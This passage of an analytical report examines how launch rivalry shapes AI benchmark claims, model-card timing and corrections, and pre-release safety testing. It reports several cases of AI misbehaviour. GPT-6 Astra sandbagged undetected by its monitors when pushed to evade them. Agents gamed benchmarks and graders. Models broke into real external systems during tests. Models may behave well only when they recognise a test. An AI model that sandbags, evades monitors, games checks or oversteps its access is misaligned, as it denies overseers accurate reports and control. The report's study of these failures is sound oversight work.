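The gap narrowed only a little with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. It scored 100 percent with the adapted setup and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

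### What the two scores can support

Astra's 62.7 percent measures what the model can do through the same minimal interface as every other model, so it is the right figure to compare with Sol's 7.8 percent. The 99.9 percent is the better guide for somebody deciding whether to use the product, because it measures what a developer can get from Astra with OpenAI's memory features, which any paying customer can use.

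Many reports of the launch compared GPT-6's score of 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did too. Both scores are correct, but they come from different setups, so the comparison credits the model with progress that came partly from the setup. ARC Prize's *Results* makes this mistake easy by listing the two scores, 99.95 and 7.78 percent, in one column.

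Astra still scores far higher than Sol when both models use the same setup. The gap is about 55 points with the standard setup and about 60 with memory switched on, where Sol scored 38.3 percent and Astra scored 98.6 percent at maximum effort. The 60-point figure is rougher because Sol played the public games and Astra played the hidden ones. The mismatched comparison gives a gap of 92 points.

The standard setup may favor some models over others, even though it is the same for all of them. When it deletes a model's earlier reasoning, a model trained to rely on that reasoning loses more than one that writes everything down in its notes. Other companies' models can also gain a great deal from a different setup. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with it, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. The two scores are comparable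 only if they come from the same games, and Strands has a product to promote. Even so, the ranking could look very different if every company used its own setup.

TNW reports that OpenAI's embargoed draft for journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6 percent. The published post gave 99.99 percent. The first figure matches the run at maximum effort in ARC Prize's table, and the second is close to the run at high effort. OpenAI may simply have switched to the best of the six runs, which would have raised the score by about a point. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves.

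A more serious difficulty is disagreement over what the score means, which no choice of setup can settle. According to TNW, OpenAI used the score to declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### o3 and FrontierMath

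An earlier gap was harder to explain, because the public could not test the model when OpenAI announced its score. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI said that its new o3 model had solved over 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. No other model had solved more than 2 percent. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark, tested it that month and found that it solved about 10 percent.

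Epoch suggested that the scores might differ because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing, or tested a different set of problems. The December version of the benchmark had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290, but this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the larger set included the smaller one, a model that solved a quarter of the original 180 problems, or 45, and none of the new ones would still have scored about 16 percent.

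The model had changed as well. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 on an earlier benchmark before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and use in products. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised it for speed and practical use. OpenAI had also said in December that o3's highest score required a lot of computing power, and its chart showed a lower score close to the one Epoch later found. The 25 percent may therefore have been accurate for a model and an amount of computing power that customers never got, much as Meta's Arena score was accurate for a version of Maverick that people couldn't download.

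People became more suspicious of the score because OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, which was disclosed late, and had access to most of the solutions. But this access does not readily explain the gap, because if OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the released model would probably have kept much of the benefit when Epoch tested it.

Rivalry may explain why OpenAI announced the result four months before releasing the model, since an early announcement secures credit for reaching a famous milestone first, before anyone can check the claim. But OpenAI might have wanted the publicity in December even without a close rival.

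### When outsiders rerun the scores

The o3 case is famous because the gap was so large. To find out how typical it is, Epoch AI took one model from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with its own result:

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
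| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch concluded that developers' scores are mostly close to its own and that systematic exaggeration is rare. It also found no sign that companies had raised their scores by taking a vote among many attempts. Even the published score for Maverick, the model in the Arena episode, was within 3 points of Epoch's.

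The test could easily have missed a small exaggeration, because with a standard error of 2 to 3 points, a difference has to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Averaging the eight differences gives a better estimate of any general bias. The published scores were 0.7 points higher on average, with a plausible range from 1.2 points lower to 2.5 points higher if the errors were independent. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Excluding it raises the average to 1.1 points. Companies may therefore have inflated their scores by a point or two, but not by 10 or 15.

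This is strong evidence that competition does not routinely make companies publish false scores. GPQA Diamond is one of the few tests that most developers report, so they have as much reason to exaggerate their scores on it as on almost any other test.

This benchmark is also one of the easiest on which to catch false scores, because outsiders can get the questions, the marking is automatic and the setup hardly matters. Epoch warns that its results may not hold for other benchmarks. It also included only each developer's best model among those it had tested, all from 2023 to 2025. The table is therefore weak evidence about agent benchmarks, where changing the harness can move a score by more than any difference in the table.

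### Scores that anyone can repeat and that still mislead

Even if an independent rerun reproduces a score, the score may not mean what people think it means. Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task. Epoch notes that an agent with web access may find the original dataset, or a site that has copied part of it, so testers have to keep updating a list of forbidden sites. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that even an agent that did nothing scored 38 percent on the airline tasks in tau-bench, a test of customer service. Some customers in the test ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, and the scoring program counted the lack of a reply as a correct refusal.

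Rerunning the same agent would give 38 percent again, so finding the fault means reading what the agent did or trying an agent that should fail.

When a second AI model does the grading, a model can score well by producing what the grader rates highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Mowshowitz, a commentator, has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this. If he is right, another tester with a similar grader would confirm the high score.

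Faulty tests can also make models look worse than they are. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores only about 90 percent, and a model that scores 97 percent was probably exposed to the official answers. In September 2026, researchers reported that faulty physics benchmarks were understating what models could do.

Companies are more likely to find errors that lower their scores, because they have a reason to look for them. OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 setup because Sol's score was surprisingly low. A company is more likely to put a surprisingly high score in its launch announcement than to investigate it. If companies fix most of the errors that lower their scores and miss most of those that raise them, their published scores will be too high on average, even if everyone is honest. A rival's launch could make this bias worse by leaving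 less time to check high scores, but a company with no rivals would have it too.

### Whose score goes in the rival's column

A launch announcement usually includes scores for other companies' models. Researchers compared 40 technical reports in November 2026 and found that developers had rerun the rival models for only 8 of them. In 22, developers had copied some or all of the rivals' scores, and 8 of the reports included tests by third parties.

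Copying a rival's published score is quick, and it means a company can't weaken that score by testing the rival's model badly. But each company chose the setup for its own score, so the chart may compare two harnesses as much as two models. On SWE-bench Verified, the harness alone could reverse the order of two models that are 10 points apart.

A company that reruns a rival's model can test both models with the same setup, which is fairer if the setup suits both. But the company has spent months learning how to get the best out of its own model, and it may run the rival's on default settings. An interface that discards reasoning, or a token limit that is too low, would then unintentionally make the rival's model look weak. The company would also have little reason to investigate a rival's disappointing score as carefully as OpenAI investigated Sol's.

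Independent testers avoid the conflict of interest, and their results can change the ranking. TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's own collection of benchmarks, no better than the model it replaced and 5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize measured different abilities, so this result doesn't contradict Astra's high score on the puzzle games.

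Third-party tests and careful reruns take time to arrange. A company that launches two days after a rival can copy the rival's published scores in an afternoon, but it would struggle to learn how to run an unfamiliar model well in two days. A close race should therefore lead to more copying. Researchers could test this by recording how recently the rival models in each technical report had come out.

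## Model documentation that arrives late or needs correcting

Readers can judge a benchmark score only if they know how the company ran the test. The fullest account is usually in the model card or system card, which also covers what a launch chart leaves out. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than the model it replaced. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected.

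A model card lets readers check which dangers the company looked for. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. A card can also identify the version the company tested. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the results come from the publicly available version unless the card specifies another. A similar statement from Meta would have prevented much of the confusion over Llama 4 Maverick.

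Until the model card appears, the launch announcement is the company's main account of the model. Outsiders can run public benchmarks on a released model, but they cannot see the results of the company's own safety tests or tell whether it ran any.

### Late, thin and missing documents in 2025

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would report on every major new model, including its safety tests and significant limitations. They made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) recount in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline for publishing the reports.

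| Model or product | Release | Document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Model card in mid-April, technical report on 17 June | About 3 weeks, then 84 days |
| Llama 4 | 5 April | Model card on the same day | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

Google said that the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published a model card. The full technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came out on the day Google declared the model generally available, so Google broadly did what it had said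 it would. But people had been using the model since March, and calling it experimental did not change the risks of using it.

OpenAI's Deep Research also came out before its system card. OpenAI first offered it only to subscribers paying $200 a month, and published the card when it extended access to its other paying customers.

OpenAI gave a different reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without its own system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. This was consistent with the 2023 promise, which covered only models more powerful than the best then available. This reasoning also let OpenAI decide which of its models were important enough to document.

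xAI gave little public explanation for Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but for six weeks nobody outside could read the results.

Llama 4's documentation was on time, but Nolan and Kahn reported that critics had called it short and lacking in detail. Publication dates alone would therefore make Meta look like the most transparent company in the table.

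### The position in 2026

By 2026 the main documents were usually appearing on the day of release, at least at three of the largest developers:

| Model | Date of card | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | With release, but a promised report on sabotage came 5 days later |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | With release |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | With release |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | With release |
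| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | With release, and days before most customers had access |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | With general release, but 13 days after the announcement |

For Fable 5, Anthropic's launch post referred readers to the system card for the full assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 likewise describes the model as one the company is releasing. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with ordinary subscribers due to follow within days. Most customers could therefore read Astra's card before they could use the model.

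Gemini 4 Argon is harder to classify. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced it on 30 September as "rolling out soon", but only a small group of cybersecurity specialists could use it. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google published benchmark scores that day and said the model beat GPT-6 Astra on several tests. Bloomberg reported the same day that some Google employees had found the model's performance lacking, and Google called that report inaccurate. The public could not judge who was right for almost two weeks.

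On 13 October, a second *Gemini 4 Argon* post (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that the model was open to developers, businesses and consumers. Two hours later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described its safeguards. Google's model card was available in time for the model's release, but readers who wanted to check the earlier claim that the model had overtaken a rival had to wait 13 days for it.

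These six releases are no guide to Meta or xAI, the companies behind Llama 4's thin documentation and Grok 4's late card.

### What the law requires

Frontier developers now have a legal reason, as well as their voluntary promises, to publish documentation on time. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the developer of a new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. The report must cover basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far third-party evaluators took part. Developers can include all of this in a system card.

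The law defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, but exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. The legal deadline for a staged release like Argon's may therefore depend on what the first users were doing with the model.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This rule does not cover ordinary benchmark scores, so a company that exaggerated its model's programming ability would not break it.

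New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, resembles the Californian law and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give regulators a safety report before they put a powerful new model on the European market. They have to publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce serious risks, so regulators may receive a full report on time without the public seeing any of it.

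In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The allegation, which OpenAI denied, concerned missing safeguards rather than a late or inaccurate document.

SB 53 is probably not the only reason that companies began publishing model documentation more promptly. Google published the Gemini 3 Pro card the day it released the model in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, although the governor had already signed the law. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google promised more essential information than earlier cards had given.

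### What the changelogs record

A model card published on time can still contain errors. Some companies list corrections in a changelog at the front of the document, which gives outsiders a rare record of mistakes the company has admitted.

Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 on launch day. The card originally charted the model's scores on the public test problems of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, and reported that the model had trained only on the separate public training problems. But Anthropic had shuffled the two sets together to make its training data, so the model may have already seen some of the puzzles in the test. Rerunning the test would not have exposed this fault. Anthropic replaced the chart with scores on hidden problems that it had not used in training.

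Sorting the entries in four changelogs by type gives this picture:

| Card | Typing, names and layout | Wrong figures or facts | Changes in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several typing errors and a wrong caption | ARC-AGI-1 chart and training data | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A benchmark's name, capital letters | Four scores, by at most 0.24 points | A safety promise narrowed |
| Claude Fable 5 | Spelling and formatting | Wrong model name on charts, wrong effort level for one test | Safeguards changed |
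| GPT-6 Astra | A section renamed | HealthBench scores | More caveats on alignment tests, one chart removed |

Most of the corrections are small. Three of the four Opus 4.6 scores fell because Anthropic improved how it detects cheating, such as when a model finds a leaked answer online. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the best single-agent score dropped from 83.97 to 83.73 percent, a difference of three answers out of 1,266. For a version using several agents, Anthropic reran 11 suspicious answers with the leaks blocked, and 8 were still correct.

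All four corrected scores went down, but this is weak evidence that errors tend to inflate published scores, because a better search for cheating can only lower a score.

OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores, which measure how well a model answers medical questions, 19 days after Astra's release. The changelog attributes the error to a misconfigured test but doesn't list the old or new scores, so a reader without an earlier copy of the card can't tell whether the error was large or which models it favored.

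No entry reversed a main safety conclusion. OpenAI came closest when it revised its alignment section six days after the launch, leaving the results unchanged but making weaker claims about them. It explained which tests it had built after training the model, and warned that finding no failures in the tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere. It also removed a chart "to reduce confusion".

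A change in a document's meaning can reflect a change in policy rather than a mistake. The original version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 accurately described safeguards that would have quietly made the model less helpful for some AI research. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic abandoned that policy after an outcry from researchers and then rewrote the description.

The Opus 4.6 changelog also shows that a correction can itself be slightly wrong. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic promised sabotage reports for all future frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities. The original version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 restated this promise without the words "frontier" and "clearly". Anthropic later restored "frontier" to mirror the earlier commitment accurately, but still left out "clearly". The difference had no effect in this case, because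 Anthropic had already prepared the report for Opus 4.6.

### More errors or more candour?

It would be a mistake to rank companies by the length of their changelogs. The number of corrections a company records depends on three things:

recorded corrections = errors made × share found × share recorded

Suppose one company makes 10 errors in a model card, finds 9 and records all 9 in its changelog. Another makes 40, finds 10 and records 4. The first company's changelog lists more than twice as many errors, although its card had a quarter as many.

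A model card's length also affects how many corrections it needs. The Opus 4.6 card runs to more than 200 pages and has eight changelog entries, some of them about capitalization and links. A six-page card has far less room for error but also gives readers far less information.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that Google may update its model cards from time to time. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, gives one date for each card, which is when Google published or last updated it, and doesn't describe what changed. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, so anyone relying on the list would think the card appeared three months after the model, although the first version appeared after about three weeks. A later update would also make a card that was published on time look late.

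A fairer comparison would have outsiders check the same number of claims in each company's card. They could compare a chart with the text or a promise with its original wording, as anyone can with the two Opus cards. They would need the company's help to find a misconfigured test.

### Can rivalry explain lateness or errors?

Critics blamed competition for the model documentation missing in 2025. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be first. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said companies unable to keep even basic promises were releasing models too quickly. Both had good reason to suspect competition, but neither could compare how the companies behaved with and without close competitors.

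A race to launch first could well explain why a model card was missing on launch day, since writing one takes time even after the tests are finished. It is a poorer explanation for a card that was still missing three or six weeks later, when the model was already out. Staff may have moved on to the next model, or the company may have seen little to gain from publishing the card, which could happen even without competitors.

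Two launches in September 2026 suggest that close rivalry does not reliably delay model documentation. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart, each with its model.

Competition probably influenced when Google announced Argon. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models in the preceding days. Google's chief executive had also said in May that its next major model would arrive in June. Announcing the scores early let Google answer its rivals before most people could use the model. But Google waited 13 days before the general release, and giving cybersecurity specialists early access is also a reasonable safety measure.

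Errors are even harder to link to rivals. Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro, and the Opus card contained the most serious factual mistake in the four changelogs. An extra day of review might have caught that mistake, and would probably have caught the wrong model name on the Fable 5 charts, which Anthropic fixed within two days. The correction that came from better cheating detection is different, because Anthropic improved its method only after the launch. Showing that rivalry increased the number of errors would require similar cards from quieter periods, which are scarce. Schenck says it is now difficult to think of a week without several new models.

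Rules about timing could also lead to fewer late model cards but more that need correcting. A company hurrying to match a rival can no longer legally launch in California and write the card three weeks later, so it may rush the card instead. Readers would still be better off than with no card at launch, because they can find and report mistakes in a published one.

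## Safety evaluations run against a release date

If training overruns and the launch date stays fixed, safety testers have less time with the model before people start using it. The company can publish a model card three weeks late, but it can't make up the missed pre-release testing after launch. Shorter testing tends to make a model look safer than it is, because testers have less time to bring out its full abilities and fewer chances to see rare behavior.

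### What a short test misses

Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, takes trial and error with different prompts, tools and scaffolds (the software that runs the model). When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026, the model scored more than twice as high on one automated test of AI research skills with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Testing with only the standard scaffold would have underestimated what the model could do.

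Anthropic takes some precautions against underestimating its models. It tests versions without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, since refusals would hide what the models can do. It also tests snapshots from several stages of training and uses the highest score any of them reached. Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's ability on a leaderboard, but it is the cautious choice when testing for dangerous abilities.

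Rare behaviour is a matter of arithmetic. If a model does something dangerous with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An evaluation of 500 runs has a 39 percent chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and an evaluation of 3,000 runs has a 95 percent chance.

Testers who see no failures in n runs can use the same formula to work out how common the behaviour might still be. The upper 95 percent bound on its rate is about 3/n, the rate at which there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures.

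| Runs | Chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 behaviour | Upper bound on the rate if testers see no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1 in 33 |
| 500 | 39% | 1 in 167 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 1 in 3,333 |

Even after 3,000 clean runs, a model could have a misbehavior rate of one in 1,000 runs. If customers start a million runs a day, that could mean 1,000 cases of misbehavior daily. Lowering the upper bound on that rate to one in a million would take three million runs without a failure.

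These figures assume that the runs are independent and represent how people will use the model. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times. If the model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, they learn little more from the 3,000 runs than from 30, and the dangerous behaviour could still occur in about 10 percent of scenarios even if no run showed it. The figures also assume that reviewers notice the behaviour when it occurs. If they read only one run in ten, they have a 26 percent chance of finding a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

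With more computers, evaluators can do more runs in the same week, but they still need time to invent new scenarios, improve a scaffold or work out why a model did something odd.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing, recently giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* contrasts the shorter testing time with the six months that testers had for GPT-4 in 2023, and links the change to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. The word "reckless" in the headline comes from one current tester.

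OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened its evaluations. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Automation can make up for lost test runs, but it does much less to make up for lost time on elicitation. GPT-4's testing time may also be an unusually high standard for comparison, since a company that releases smaller updates more often has less new behaviour to examine each time.

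In July 2026, some outside testers were still complaining to Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to a model, with capped usage, so they ran out of requests before finishing a large test. If such a cap allowed 100 long runs a day, five days would give the 500 runs in the table and a month would give 3,000.

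Axios did not name the companies or say how many testers complained, so its article is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said testing periods are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he said. Testers would depend on a company's goodwill even if it had no rivals, but competition gives the company another reason to hurry them.

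Anthropic began testing Opus 4.6 during training, so its own staff had more than the last few days before launch to evaluate it. But some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on tests of hacking or independent work, so the staff still had to test the finished model.

Some evaluators think a release date is the wrong deadline. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad goals would do harm during training or internal tests, before any customer used it. During a safety test the week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

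One alternative is to inspect companies on a fixed schedule. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It assessed all four companies over the same month, so the timing did not depend on any one company's launch.

### A model that helped to test itself

The system card for Opus 4.6 is unusually direct about hurried safety testing. Anthropic reported that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure".

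Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could interfere with the tests meant to measure it. The company did not think this risk was significant for Opus 4.6 because it believed its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

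The lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds, because some of the tests that might have found any ran on software that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair. The reasoning is only partly circular, though, because three outside groups (the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs) also tested the model, and Anthropic examined how it behaved when staff and some customers tried it before the launch.

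Ordinary mistakes are probably the more likely danger. Suppose an engineer asks the model to fix a test that keeps crashing, and the model's fix makes the test skip its hardest cases. The test now finishes with a plausible score, so a busy engineer may not look further. Anthropic warned that teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand if development schedules stayed so tight.

Anthropic did not explain the time pressure, so the passage is evidence of haste but not of its cause. As with the changelogs, a company that did not disclose such pressure would look more careful than one that did.

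Test records can also contain important evidence that nobody has read. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on a search by AI agents, which missed some relevant transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, before the model's release, and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

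Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. In all four, the test's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The incident was therefore not clear evidence that Opus 4.6 had bad goals, but people judging the model's safety would have wanted to know about it.

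Haste explains the original miscount well, but the hurry came from a wish to disclose the incidents, not from a rival's launch. A small test could also easily miss such events. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and at that rate a set of 3,000 runs would have only about a 6 percent chance of containing at least one.

### A survey of 16 employees

For one risk, Anthropic's automated tests had stopped being useful before Opus 4.6 came out. The company wanted to know whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, which might dangerously speed up AI development. Anthropic could easily rule this out for models that scored low enough on the tests, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoff scores. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model could fully automate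 that work.

METR spent more than seven weeks in March and April 2026 examining this argument, which Anthropic had repeated in a report on the risks of its models. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most serious criticisms of the survey concern its design. Employees had to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability they could choose was "below 50 percent", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same unanimous answer as sixteen who put it at zero.

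Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had lowered their estimates on reflection. Anthropic selected people whose answers implied more danger, so its follow-up could make the model look less capable but was unlikely to make it look more capable. The same bias can affect benchmark scores when a company investigates only the disappointing ones. METR rated the bias in Anthropic's follow-up a minor problem. It had seen only summaries of the conversations but found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard to change their answers.

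One of the five never gave a direct answer about the threshold, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR's original review called this a significant fault. It also objected that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements in the survey question, which slightly overstated the result. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, so it wrote an updated review without these criticisms. METR's summary explains that it published both versions and advised people to read the original. That was sensible, because someone who read only the main findings of the updated review would read that METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence.

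METR also questioned whether full automation was the right threshold, since AI could still be dangerous if it greatly sped up research without replacing researchers completely. For example, it could run and analyse every experiment while people chose what to study.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied heavily on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

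More time would have fixed only some of the survey's faults. METR especially doubted that employees could judge the limits of a model they had used only briefly, and a later survey would have reduced that problem. A few more days might also have allowed more than 16 people to take part. But adding an option for probabilities below 1 percent and replacing the leading wording with neutral wording would have taken almost no extra time.

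METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence could not have existed before the launch. Customers were in effect taking part in the safety test, and they would have been among the first harmed if it had gone badly.

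### Low risk, weak evidence

In August 2026, Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR again agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion but found the evidence for it too weak. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted low risk as the best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had convinced them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

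A method that would miss a high risk provides little information when it finds a low one. Suppose someone starts out 80 percent sure that the risk is low. If the method reports low risk 95 percent of the time when that is true, but also 80 percent of the time when the risk is high, a reassuring result should raise their confidence only to 83 percent. If the method gave false reassurance only 10 percent of the time, the same result would raise it to 97 percent. (These numbers are illustrative.)

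The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic and colleagues did the work under older terms, before Anthropic gave some METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The report covered several models, not a single release, so a launch date doesn't obviously explain these weaknesses. The report's argument may also weaken over time. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, its successor needs a new argument.

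METR had much greater access for two assessments it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives the clearest example in these reviews of competition making a claim harder to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions may have been justified, since publishing the details could have intensified the race, but they left the public to consider METR's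 judgment without most of the evidence for it. More time would not have solved this problem, and even researchers who had seen the evidence were quite uncertain how to interpret it.

### What another month would not cure

If a model can tell when it is being tested, it may behave well only in tests. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 was about this risk. METR thought that test recognition might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

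Extra runs are a poor remedy when a model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs when it thinks the situation is real, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 tests out of 100. Testers will then see the behaviour once in 100,000 runs on average. If the model never recognised a test, 3,000 runs would give them a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour, but here the chance is 3 percent. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs will reveal the behaviour.

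A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. To check for this in Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried suppressing the internal activity that represents being tested, then looked at whether the model's behavior changed. The research needed for such methods may take much longer than the time between two launches.

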